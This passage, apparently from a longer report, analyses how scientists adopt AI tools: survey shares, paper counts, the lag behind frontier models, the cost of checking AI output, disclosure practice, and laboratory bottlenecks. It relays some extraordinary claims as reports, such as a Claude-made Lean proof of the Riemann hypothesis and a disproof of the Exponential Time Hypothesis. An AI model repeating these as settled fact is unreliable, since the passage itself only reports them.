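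One would expect these results if plain-language use had reduced the learning cost L. Bianchini and colleagues found that, before language models, scientists who had worked with computer scientists were much more likely to adopt AI. But essays about ChatGPT would produce the same pattern, because lecturers in any field can write about exam cheating without a computer scientist's help. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites evidence that generative AI papers grew especially fast in education, psychology, the social sciences and the arts, where AI's effects on society have become a major subject of research.

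Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, avoid this problem by using more than keywords to classify AI papers. They separate papers that apply an existing model, adapt one to a new problem, develop new AI methods or only discuss AI, and they exclude the last group. Without a similar step, the 19.8 percent figure is weak evidence that scientists can now use AI in their research without a specialist's help.

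### From trying a chatbot to relying on an agent

Elsevier's *Researcher of the Future* (2025) surveyed 3,234 researchers in 113 countries and found that 58 percent had used AI for work by August or September 2025, up from 37 percent in early 2024. Eighty-four percent had used AI tools for any purpose.

These two points are enough to draw an S-curve if we assume a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 percent, b is 0.55 and the rise from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes eight years. With a ceiling of 70 percent, b is 0.94 and the rise takes less than five. Both curves fit the data equally well, as in the earlier example of the two hypothetical tools.

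However, both curves pass 10 percent of their ceilings in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Some researchers were already using older kinds of AI, but the more likely explanation is that use jumped when ChatGPT was released and then rose more slowly. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* discusses a 2023 *Nature* survey of postdoctoral researchers in which 31 percent already used generative AI, 60 percent of them at least weekly. The threshold account predicts such a jump for a free tool.

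Reported use varies widely across more recent surveys, largely because they measure different things. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers 1,260 quantitative social scientists, and APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers 322 policy researchers, whose answers PolicyViz (2026) describes in more detail. Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) draws on more than 10,400 responses from around the world. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists for Google. The table runs from the loosest measures to the most demanding.

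| Measure of reported use | Share | Respondents | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have ever used generative AI in research | 81% | Quantitative social scientists | Anthropic |
| Used an AI assistant for research in the past year | 84% | Policy researchers | PolicyViz |
| Use an AI assistant at least weekly | Nearly two-thirds | Policy researchers | APPAM |
| Frequently use AI to gather information and edit | Nearly 50% | Researchers worldwide | Springer Nature |
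| Use some form of AI every day | Nearly half | Scientists | Codreanu and colleagues |
| Use an AI assistant every day | A third | Policy researchers | PolicyViz |
| Use a coding agent more than once a week | 20% | Quantitative social scientists | Anthropic |

The samples differ too much to compare the rows precisely. But two of the surveys asked the same people about more than one level of use, and in both, far fewer people reported regular use. Among policy researchers, 84 percent had used AI in the past year, and a third used it every day. Among social scientists, 81 percent had used generative AI at least once, and 20 percent regularly used a coding agent.

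### Which social scientists use coding agents

In its survey in February and March 2026, Anthropic asked researchers whether they used an agent such as its own Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex more than once a week. Chatbots mostly help with one request at a time, whereas these agents can carry out a whole analysis, so they can replace a much larger part of the work.

Regular use was 39 percent among economists, 25 percent among political scientists, 6 percent in both public health and communication, and 4 percent in education. The share of researchers who had used AI at all also differed between fields, but by less. An economist who already writes code for most projects has more to gain from an agent, and less to learn, than an education researcher who seldom writes code.

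Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents weekly, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use these agents as those with typically female names, though the gap in whether they had ever used AI was much smaller. The gender gap in coding agent use remained when Anthropic compared people in the same discipline and at the same career stage, so it isn't simply a result of economics having more men.

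The sample was self-selected. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to paid Claude accounts, and it expects that respondents used AI more than other social scientists did. An earlier group that received a more general invitation was fairly similar, which eases this concern somewhat. The offer may also have attracted researchers without a paid account, which would make regular use of agents look less common than it was. Anthropic also sells one of the products, though its finding that four out of five social scientists were not using one does not favor its commercial interest.

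The 20 percent excludes researchers who used agents only through ordinary desktop apps, because Anthropic asked only about agents that run in a command line, a window where the user types instructions to the computer. Desktop apps for agents have since become more common, and Claude Science came out three months after the survey ended. The figure is probably higher now, especially in fields where few people are comfortable with a command line.

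Coding is also the most common use of AI among these researchers, whether or not they use coding agents. Ninety-seven percent of those who used coding agents had AI write code for data analysis, as did 77 percent of the other AI users. Together they make up about two-thirds of all respondents. Only a third of AI users had AI draft any prose, though many used it to edit.

This is not typical of all scientists. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI in Sociological Research* that sociologists used generative AI less for planning, data collection and analysis than for other work. Anthropic's respondents were all quantitative researchers, whereas many sociologists work with interviews or archives and have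 little code to write.

Alvero and colleagues also found surprisingly few differences between computational sociologists and other sociologists in their use of generative AI or their attitudes to it. This is better evidence for the value of plain language than the keyword counts, because it comes from individual researchers' own reports. But L is not zero even for chatbots. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, 57 percent of researchers named a lack of training and guidelines as a key obstacle to using AI more, according to Knowledgespeak.

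### Objections and disclosure

Some researchers may avoid AI for reasons unrelated to cost. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 4,003 researchers at American universities and colleges. They were deeply divided over AI, but broadly agreed that people who use it should disclose it. The adoption rule has no term for ethical objections. If a laboratory refuses to use AI on principle, a lower price or a better model won't change its decision, and the ceiling on adoption will be lower than the rule predicts.

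Despite the agreement on disclosure, counting the papers that acknowledge AI is an unreliable way to measure its use, because many authors don't acknowledge it fully. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of journal authors fail to acknowledge the extent of their use, based on an Oxford University Press survey of around 2,600 researchers. Just under three-quarters felt there was a general lack of clarity about how to disclose AI use when submitting to a journal, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Confusion may therefore explain much of the incomplete disclosure, but some authors probably also worry about how editors and reviewers will react.

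Researchers can detect some undisclosed use from the writing, because language models favour certain words and phrases. Jedlička cites a 2025 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who estimated that by September 2024 AI-assisted writing accounted for as much as 22 percent of published work in computer science and about 9 percent in mathematics. These estimates are uncertain, since authors can edit out the tell-tale phrases or pick them up from one another. They also measure help with wording, so they can include papers whose results came entirely from experiments.

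### When the results depend on a model

Use in research methods is much rarer than reported use. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, looked for papers whose methods relied on foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained by its developer at great expense, that others can reuse for many tasks. The term covers language models and models that classify images, transcribe speech or analyse protein sequences.

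The researchers listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cited them. They used AI to classify about 1.4 million passages containing those citations, and corrected the results for the AI's errors. Passages were classified by whether they mentioned the model as background, described using it as it was, or described customising it by training it further. Only using and customising counted as adoption.

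By this measure, 1.5 percent of publications in 2024 adopted a foundation model, up from 0.06 percent in 2016. About 1.1 percent used a model unchanged and 0.3 percent customised one (the figures don't sum to 1.5 because of rounding). The overall share grew by about 50 percent a year, which gives a b of roughly 0.4, closer to that of hybrid corn in Tennessee than in Iowa.

Language models account for only part of this small share. They made up 29 percent of adoptions in 2024, while vision models, which analyse images, made up nearly half. If adoptions of different kinds are spread similarly across papers, about 0.4 percent of that year's publications relied on a language model as part of their method. Including models that handle both text and images would raise the share somewhat. For comparison, 37 percent of the researchers in Elsevier's survey had used AI for work by early 2024.

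Adoption also varied greatly by field. It reached 38 percent in linguistics, 19 percent in computer science and 4.3 percent in engineering, and was at least 1 percent in 17 of the 23 fields. Linguists work with text, so a language model can process their data directly. Besides linguistics, language models were the most common kind of model only in psychology and economics. Trišović and colleagues compare their overall result with an estimate that 36 percent of biomedical studies use microscopy, an equipment-based technique that began several centuries earlier.

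Earlier studies often counted any paper that cited a model. Trišović and colleagues calculate that this would have overstated adoption by 160 percent over the previous five years, because for every 100 papers that adopted a model, another 160 only mentioned one. Their own method misses studies that use a model but cite no paper about it, such as a psychology study that used ChatGPT to sort the answers to a questionnaire and named it only in the methods section. The method probably undercounts language models the most, because many users know them as websites and have no obvious paper to cite.

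### Why another count is several times higher

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) reports that more than one in ten works in some fields relied on AI methods by 2024. The study that produced the 1.5 percent figure measured something different, so the two results need not conflict.

| | Trišović and colleagues | Castro-Torres and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
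| What counts as AI | Foundation models | Any AI method, including older neural networks |
| Where they looked | Passages that cite a model | Descriptions of methods in abstracts |
| Share of what | All publications | Works that report any research method |
| All fields, 2024 | 1.5% | No single figure |
| Broad areas, 2024 | Engineering 4.3% | Physical sciences and engineering 10.7%; life sciences 4.4%; health sciences 3.8%; social sciences and humanities 2.8% |
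| Computer science, 2024 | 19% | 23.5% |

The figure above 10 percent applies only to the physical sciences and engineering, a group that includes computer science. In the rest of science, the share was between 2.8 and 4.4 percent. The definitions can explain much of the remaining gap. For example, if 700 of 1,000 papers report a research method, 50 use some kind of AI and 15 use a foundation model, adoption is 1.5 percent (15/1,000) by the narrower definition and 7.1 percent (50/700) by the broader one.

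The two results for computer science are fairly close, perhaps because much AI work there now starts from a large pretrained model. A hospital study might instead train a small neural network from scratch on its own patients' records. Unlike Castro-Torres and colleagues, Trišović and colleagues would not count such a study.

Castro-Torres and colleagues used a language model to analyse about 228 million works. The model extracted the sentences on methods from each abstract, then classified each method as AI or not. When people checked a sample of 911 abstracts, about 86 percent of the works the model had labelled as using AI did use it, and the model had found 98 percent of the works that used AI. Its errors included labelling artificial limbs as artificial intelligence.

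Abstracts often don't mention the AI methods a paper uses, however. Castro-Torres and colleagues also analysed the full text of almost 350,000 articles published in the journal *PLOS One* between 2003 and 2024. They found AI methods in 7.6 percent of the full texts, compared with 2.1 percent of the abstracts. For articles from 2020 to 2024, the full-text share was 12.4 percent. *PLOS One* publishes mostly empirical, quantitative work, so they think the full-text share is too high for science as a whole. But the main results in the table are probably too low.

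They found that wealthy countries publish the most AI-based papers per person, but that these papers make up the largest share of national research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria. For AlphaFold, the share was highest in countries like Germany and Britain. The difference may be because many AI projects need only a computer and existing data, whereas AlphaFold is most useful to people with a laboratory. The countries in the belt may also publish relatively more engineering and computer science, which would raise their share even if their scientists were no quicker to adopt AI.

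### Code written by AI falls between the measures

Neither study would detect the most common use in Anthropic's survey. If an economist asks an agent to clean a dataset and run a regression, the paper will describe the regression, which is not an AI method, and may not cite a model. But its results depend on the agent's code being correct. About two-thirds of the social scientists in that survey had used AI to write analysis code, so a large share of quantitative social science may soon depend on language models in this way, if it doesn't already.

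The extent of dependence therefore lies somewhere between methodological use, which leaves out code, and reported use, which includes even scientists who used a chatbot once, to shorten an abstract. A better measure would be the share of papers whose results would have been different, or would not exist, without a language model. Nobody has estimated that share for science as a whole, and doing so would probably require authors to keep records of their work with AI.

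AI-written code may also take time to affect the number of published papers. In Anthropic's survey, users of coding agents had posted about 75 percent more working papers in the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. The two groups probably differed before either used an agent. Anthropic is giving some researchers access to Claude Code in an experiment that should show how much of the difference the tool causes.

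### What has changed since 2024

The paper counts from 2024 are already out of date. Research often takes a year or two to finish and publish, so many papers published in 2024 must have come from projects that began before ChatGPT's release, and hardly any could have used a coding agent.

More recent publication data cover only papers related to AI. Jedlička, citing Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, reports that AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025, to about 80,000. The number of articles in the *Nature* journals containing the words "artificial intelligence" rose more than seventy-fold between 2015 and 2025, or by about 53 percent a year, to more than 16,000. Interest is still growing quickly, but many of these papers presumably discuss AI without using it.

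If methodological use has kept growing at the 50 percent a year that Trišović and colleagues' figures imply, it will appear in about 3.4 percent of publications in 2026. That estimate could easily be too low, because scientists' use of closed models, which are available only through their developer's service, rose by 423 percent a year between 2020 and 2023, though from a small base. Use of open models rose by 24 percent a year. Most of the best-known language models are closed, so closed models' share of adoptions has probably risen since.

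### Getting a tool and keeping up with the best one

Scientists can lag in adopting AI both by taking time to start using any AI tool and by using one that is worse than the best available. Because AI tools improve every few months, the second gap can widen while a scientist is still writing up results. With cryo-electron microscopes, that gap changes slowly because a good instrument remains good for years.

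The first lag has been short by most measures of reported use. A little over three years after ChatGPT's release, 81 percent of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey had used generative AI in their research. The second lag is much longer. Trišović and colleagues found that the foundation models adopted in papers were typically at least three years old, with an average age of 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry, 5.8 in materials science and 6.0 in physics. Finishing and publishing a paper might account for about two of those years, which leaves one to four unexplained.

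The models that scientists adopt have also fallen behind new models in size, measured by parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In 2015, the average adopted model was 5.4 times larger than the average new model. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one, a 37-fold change in their relative size. Nearly three-quarters of the adopted models had fewer than a billion parameters in 2024, while nearly three-quarters of the new ones had more.

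A constant lag in years becomes more costly as progress speeds up. If the leading models grow by a factor of G each year and a scientist's model is τ years old, the leading models are

G^τ

times as large. With yearly doubling, a three-year lag means a model one-eighth the size of the largest, and a six-year lag means one sixty-fourth. If models instead triple in size every year, the same three-year lag leaves the scientist with one twenty-seventh.

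However, a model's size is only a crude guide to its usefulness. A small model may count cells in photographs well enough that a biologist would gain nothing by replacing it with a more general one. Newer models can also match older ones at a fraction of the cost, as Roodman and Bye's price estimates show. Scientists sometimes have good reason to keep an old model, because switching partway through a project would make earlier and later results hard to compare. Of the models scientists have adopted since 2019, 78 percent are open, so their users can keep the same version for as long as they like.

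Trišović and colleagues nevertheless suspect that scientists would benefit from using larger models. Papers using a model with ten times as many parameters received about 1.2 times as many citations, after they adjusted for field and year. If larger models caused the whole difference, closing the 6.9-fold gap in model size would raise citations by about 17 percent. But laboratories that can afford large models probably have other advantages too, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

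People who use hosted language models avoid part of the second lag because the provider updates the model for them. But moving from a chatbot to a coding agent requires learning a new way of working and often paying for a plan. This move also seems to favour people who already had advantages. In Anthropic's survey, researchers at top universities were 40 percent more likely than others to use coding agents, and differences between groups were larger for agents than for AI use in general.

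## Checking AI output and the need for domain judgment

A laboratory pays the purchase cost F and spends the learning time L only once, because it keeps the microscope and the skill. It spends the checking time v on every project, because each project produces new output that may be wrong in a new way. Suppose a research group spends 50 hours learning to use a coding agent and then 5 hours checking each analysis. After ten analyses, it has spent as much time checking as learning, and after a hundred, ten times as much. Cheaper models and plain-language interfaces can reduce the 50 hours of learning, but they do little to reduce the 5 hours of checking per analysis.

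Laboratories can do some checking just once, by testing a tool on cases with known answers and then relying on it for similar cases. This works well for a tool like BLAST, which does one thing and tends to make the same kinds of mistake. A language model may get a different task with every request, and its provider may replace it within months, so its past performance is weaker evidence of how well it will handle new analyses.

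### When saving ten hours isn't enough

The net gain from using a tool once, in hours, is

s − v − pH

Here s is the time the tool saves before checking, v is the time spent checking, p is the chance that a serious error survives the check, and H is the time eventually lost to such an error. In the adoption rule, the gain per project g is then s − pH.

Suppose two researchers each use AI for a job and save ten hours. A geneticist asks for a program that finds mutations linked to a disease, and a historian asks what several hundred handwritten letters show about food prices. Each output has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious error, and an uncaught error wastes 200 hours of later work. The geneticist can test the program on simulated data in which she has planted the right answers, but the historian's only real check is to read the letters.

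| Invented figures | Geneticist | Historian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved (s) | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Checking time (v) | 2.2 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Chance of an undetected error (p) | 0.25% | 2% |
| Cost of an undetected error (H) | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Expected loss from undetected errors (pH) | 0.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Net gain | 7.3 hours | −3.2 hours |

The checking times in the table are the best each researcher can choose. If every hour of checking removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, then

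p = q × exp(−kv)

where q is the chance of a serious error before checking (20 percent here) and k measures how quickly checking finds errors. It makes sense to stop when one more hour of checking would prevent less than an hour of expected loss. That happens at v = ln(kqH)/k, which leaves an expected loss of 1/k. With k = 2 for the geneticist and 0.25 for the historian, this gives the figures above. The historian is better off without the tool, although it is just as accurate for her as for the geneticist.

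Halving the error rate q would still leave the historian 0.4 hours worse off than without the tool, while doubling k would put her 2 hours ahead. In this example, making the tool's mistakes easier to find does more for adoption than halving their number.

k also depends on who is checking. Plain-language use lets a chemist run an economist's method without learning to program, but she may not notice when the model has made a mistake that an economist would spot at once. Her L has fallen much further than her v. CRISPR teams brought in specialists who knew the tool, whereas a team using AI may need one who knows the subject.

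The calculation assumes that researchers themselves lose the time their errors waste. Often, much of that loss falls on other people who build on the wrong result. If the historian skips the check, she saves ten hours, but the expected loss to everyone is 0.2 × 200, or 40 hours. AI can therefore spread quickly in a field where it does more harm than good, and surveys of use would not reveal the harm.

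### What checking involves in practice

Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* describes similar experiences from three scientists who tried Claude Science, Anthropic's app for researchers. Jérôme Lecoq found that it assembled literature reviews far faster than people could, but it sometimes made mistakes, so his team had to check the reviews carefully. It also had to be prompted to weigh the quality of papers instead of counting how many supported an idea, and even then Lecoq thought it needed more work. But it recorded the source of each fact, which should raise k because readers don't have to search for it.

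Stephen Francis said that early testers had asked for a "replication" button, which makes the app review its own output sceptically, and that the button noticeably improved accuracy. It lowers q with almost no effort from the user, but it probably can't replace an outside check, since a model may repeat a misunderstanding when it reviews its own work. All three scientists planned to keep using the app, though they may be more enthusiastic than most because Anthropic had given at least two of them early access.

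Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026). Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications because they worried about subtle errors and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured hypothesis. A missing study is harder to notice than a wrong sentence because nothing in the answer points to it. Besides checking the final answer, researchers may also need to know whether an agent followed the method they asked for and which files it opened.

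One early-career biologist in the interviews deliberately limited AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. People learn to recognise a bad analysis partly by doing analyses themselves, so a laboratory that hands all of them to an agent may save time now but have fewer people able to check the agent later. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this worry is, but any resulting loss of expertise would take years to appear in a survey.

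OpenAI has much more data on how scientists respond to AI output. *Science at the Frontier*, published by Liao and colleagues in November 2026, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists, all enrolled in an OpenAI programme that gives academic researchers free access to ChatGPT. All three authors work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* estimates that 1.3 million people use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics each week, so the study covers about one in 700 of them, and its participants are probably among the keenest users.

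On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives a follow-up rate of 38 percent for writing and communication, and 34 percent each for research software and for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise.

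The follow-up rate is at best a rough guide to v. It includes requests to polish a paragraph, which aren't checks, and leaves out everything scientists do outside the chat, such as rerunning code or opening the cited paper. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages, so nobody could confirm that OpenAI's automatic tools had sorted them correctly. The comparison within tasks is more convincing because it removes the differences between, say, writing and coding. It suggests that harder scientific requests need more supervision, as one would expect if their errors are more common or more serious.

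Liao and colleagues also surveyed 251 of the participants. About 45 percent said the time it takes to check and correct output limits the tool's value, and 智东西 reports that this was the most common complaint. Some of the other 55 percent presumably use ChatGPT for work that is easy to check, but others may check very little.

The respondents estimated that, without AI, work of the same quality would take 2.83 times as long in research coding but only 1.35 times as long in research management, such as organising projects. If those estimates are right, AI saves 65 percent of the time in coding and 26 percent in management. The difference may be partly because scientists can test code by running it. But the respondents were guessing, and they had signed up for the tool. 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville,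 who doubts the estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity.

### Judging whether a question is worth asking

A correct answer can still be a waste of time if the question didn't matter or a better method was available. Rerunning the code won't reveal either problem. The researcher has to judge the question and the method before starting, and a mistake may waste the whole project.

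Scientists already ask AI for help with such decisions. In Liao and colleagues' data, 68 percent had sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. They usually made the first choice themselves. According to 智东西, scientists asked ChatGPT to refine an idea they already had in about 36 percent of these messages, and to help with a specific question they supplied in about 35 percent. They asked it to propose the question in about 23 percent.

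Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can make such choices in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

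Models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other researchers' scores matched the researcher's preference 77 percent of the time. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tests of agents, so skill at other tasks apparently didn't carry over to this one.

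With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. The human standard is also less reliable than it appears from the 77 percent figure. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal before the discussions, and a commenter on the *TASTE* forum post doubted that the judges had enough resources for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful research.

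Some of the models' failures may be easy to fix. The full *TASTE* paper reports that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, even when instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from those 18 pairs raised models' scores by 17 points. Fable 5's score also rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer.

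AI safety may be an unusually hard field for this test, because many of its questions concern future systems that nobody can yet observe. But checking AI output is difficult in other fields too. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. After training on the scientists' ratings, a fairly small model did up to 27 percent better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

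Training on experts' ratings may therefore teach a model much of what experts like. It is harder to say whether it teaches good judgment, because Evans also found that scientists favoured ideas resembling their own and preferred probable ideas to novel ones. A model that learned their preferences perfectly would do the same. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists using AI already reported a shift towards safer questions and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

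Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI safety researchers can hand AI tasks that have an easily verified numerical score, but still have to decide which scores are worth improving and why. Researchers may need to supply less of this judgment as they find ways to score more kinds of work. Some questions are harder to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

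### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is the best case against the idea that checking will hold AI back. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language with a small, well-tested program that confirms every step follows from the ones before it. If the program accepts the proof, the chance of a hidden logical error is close to zero, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. So v no longer grows with the length of the argument, and p is almost zero. Mathematicians also need no samples or instruments, so C is small.

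Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a claimed Lean proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced three new results in mathematics, computer science and physics. One was that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain computing problems are, is false.

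Easy checking probably helps AI spread in mathematics in two ways. It lets mathematicians accept an AI's proof without trusting the AI, and it lets developers train models on problems where a computer can mark the answers. The second effect raises the gain g as well as lowering v, so easier checking can't be the only reason mathematicians adopt AI. Many may use it mainly because it has become very good at mathematics.

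AI-written mathematics still needs human readers. Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose until a person or program translates it into Lean. Even when a proof has been machine-checked, somebody has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, because an error in a definition can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Mathematicians can also have a correct proof without understanding why the result is true or knowing what to do with it. OpenAI called the manuscripts behind its October results "a form of raw research data", and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to make sense of them. This work still required people who knew the field, even where the company was confident of the answer.

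### Which other sciences could check automatically

Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, argues that computers make discoveries when they work in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules. He thinks that only members of a scientific community can decide what counts as data. His conclusion that AI can never make a genuine discovery without such membership seems too strong, since it depends on a narrow idea of discovery. But a closed space also makes automatic checks possible, so his distinction is a useful guide to where AI output will be easy to check.

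| Field | Available check | What people must still judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | A program verifies each step of a proof | Whether the formal statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Scientific software | Tests on simulated data with known answers | Whether real data resemble the simulation |
| Weather and engineering models | Comparison with later measurements | Whether the model holds in conditions nobody has measured |
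| Protein structure | Comparison with experimental structures | Whether the prediction holds when the protein changes shape |
| History and much of social science | Searches for misquoted or invented sources | Whether the interpretation is sound |

Researchers in theoretical computer science, and in the parts of cryptography and physics that rest on proofs, could adopt Lean much as mathematicians have. Checks in other fields are less complete. A test on simulated data can show that a program does what its author intended, but not whether the intention was right. For example, an economist's AI agent may run a regression correctly but leave out a variable that would have reversed the result.

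Fields that already rely on simulations have a head start in checking AI output. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, explains that weather forecasters and engineers use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to decide whether to trust a model. Roughly, they check that the program solves its equations correctly, compare its results with the real world, and estimate how far off its predictions could be. Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling have developed a way to estimate how uncertainty in a neural network's internal settings affects some of its predictions. Reliable error estimates would let scientists concentrate their checking on doubtful cases, which would raise k. Highfield cautions that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect when a chatbot makes things up.

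Scientists' expectations fit this pattern. Liao and colleagues asked survey respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. According to 智东西, 31 percent of those in mathematics and statistics and 28 percent in computer science expected AI to cut that to under three years, compared with only 10 percent in engineering. Engineers also have to build and test things, so easier checking may explain only part of the difference. The survey covered about 250 people, so the group for each field must have been small.

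### What journals ask and what reviewers can trust

Scientists usually have to decide whether to believe each other's published results without repeating the work. To help, journals require authors to disclose their use of AI. Reviewers can use a disclosure to decide where to look, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the output.

Journals apply these rules unevenly. Research Agenda reports that in the Oxford University Press survey, 42 percent of those who had recently published an article said the journal had asked whether they used AI, 40 percent said it had not, and the rest were unsure. Among people who had recently published a book, 52 percent said nobody had asked, and for grant applications the figure was 61 percent. Funders seem to have as much reason as journals to ask, since AI's weaker judgment about what to study could do the most damage in proposals.

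This helps explain why so many authors don't fully disclose their AI use, since some are never asked. If reviewers trust a paper less after an honest answer, the disclosure rule also penalises the people who follow it. Oxford University Press has since issued guidelines that emphasise transparent disclosure and human accountability. The International Science Council is supporting work on a global reporting standard, which would at least let readers compare disclosures.

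The same survey found lower use in the fields where checking is hardest to automate. Thirty-five percent of researchers in the arts and humanities never used AI tools in their research, compared with 18 percent in the social sciences and 15 percent in science, technology and medicine. The effort of checking AI output may be part of the reason, but scholars in the humanities may also gain less from AI or object to it more.

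Reviewers have often taken clear writing as a sign of careful work, but AI makes clear writing easy to produce. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals by six models with papers that scientists in the same areas later published. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind them in expected success. Reviewers who judge by polish will therefore overrate AI-written work, and they have to spend more time on the substance to be as confident as before.

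More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's data had used ChatGPT to evaluate manuscripts, 许 reports, although many journals restrict or forbid it. This could save reviewers time, but it could also make the review less independent of the author's own checks. Suppose an author's checks miss one error in five, and a reviewer's checks would miss half of all errors. If the two miss errors independently, one error in ten gets past both. If they rely on the same model and the reviewer misses everything the author missed, one in five does.

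## Why data and laboratory work still set the pace

In much of biology and chemistry, researchers can check an AI's suggestion only by doing an experiment. The checking cost v then includes materials, bench time and waiting, and reading the output more carefully won't reduce it. A tool can reach thousands of laboratories within months of its release, but each idea it produces still takes about as long to test as an idea from any other source.

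José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google DeepMind that generates and ranks hypotheses. Within two days it returned five explanations, with the team's own at the top, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Having that suggestion at the start might have saved the team years, but it would not have saved the whole decade. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. A team without those results would still have had to test the five explanations.

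### One hypothesis from suggestion to result

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project in enough detail to time many of its steps. Robin is an AI system from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory. It reads the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results, but people do the bench work. The researchers asked it to propose treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally swallows debris from the light-sensing cells, but often does this poorly in people with the disease.

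Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed looking for drugs that make these cells swallow more. It then drew on about 400 papers to suggest 30 existing drugs. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and Co-Scientist do in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months, but is sceptical that they will speed up science soon.

The researchers picked Robin's top five suggestions. Robin had proposed feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because of what was available, so the experiment tested something slightly different from what happens in the eye. The table gives the time for one round.

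| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Robin reads the literature and proposes drugs | Hours |
| Cells grow until they cover the bottom of each well | Probably several days |
| Cells mature | 7 days |
| Cells soak in the drug | 1 hour |
| Cells swallow the beads | 3 hours |
| A machine measures how brightly each cell glows | Same day |

The test itself took an afternoon, after more than a week of waiting for the cells.

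One of the five, a compound called Y-27632, made the cells swallow more beads. Robin recommended finding out which genes the compound switched on, so the team repeated the experiment with fresh cells, extracted their RNA and sequenced it. In a third experiment, the team tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Three experiments in a row would need at least three weeks just for the cells to mature. A well-organised laboratory can avoid some of that wait by keeping mature cells ready, since the same cells work for any drug. But it can't prepare if the next experiment needs, say, a mouse with a mutation that the previous experiment identified.

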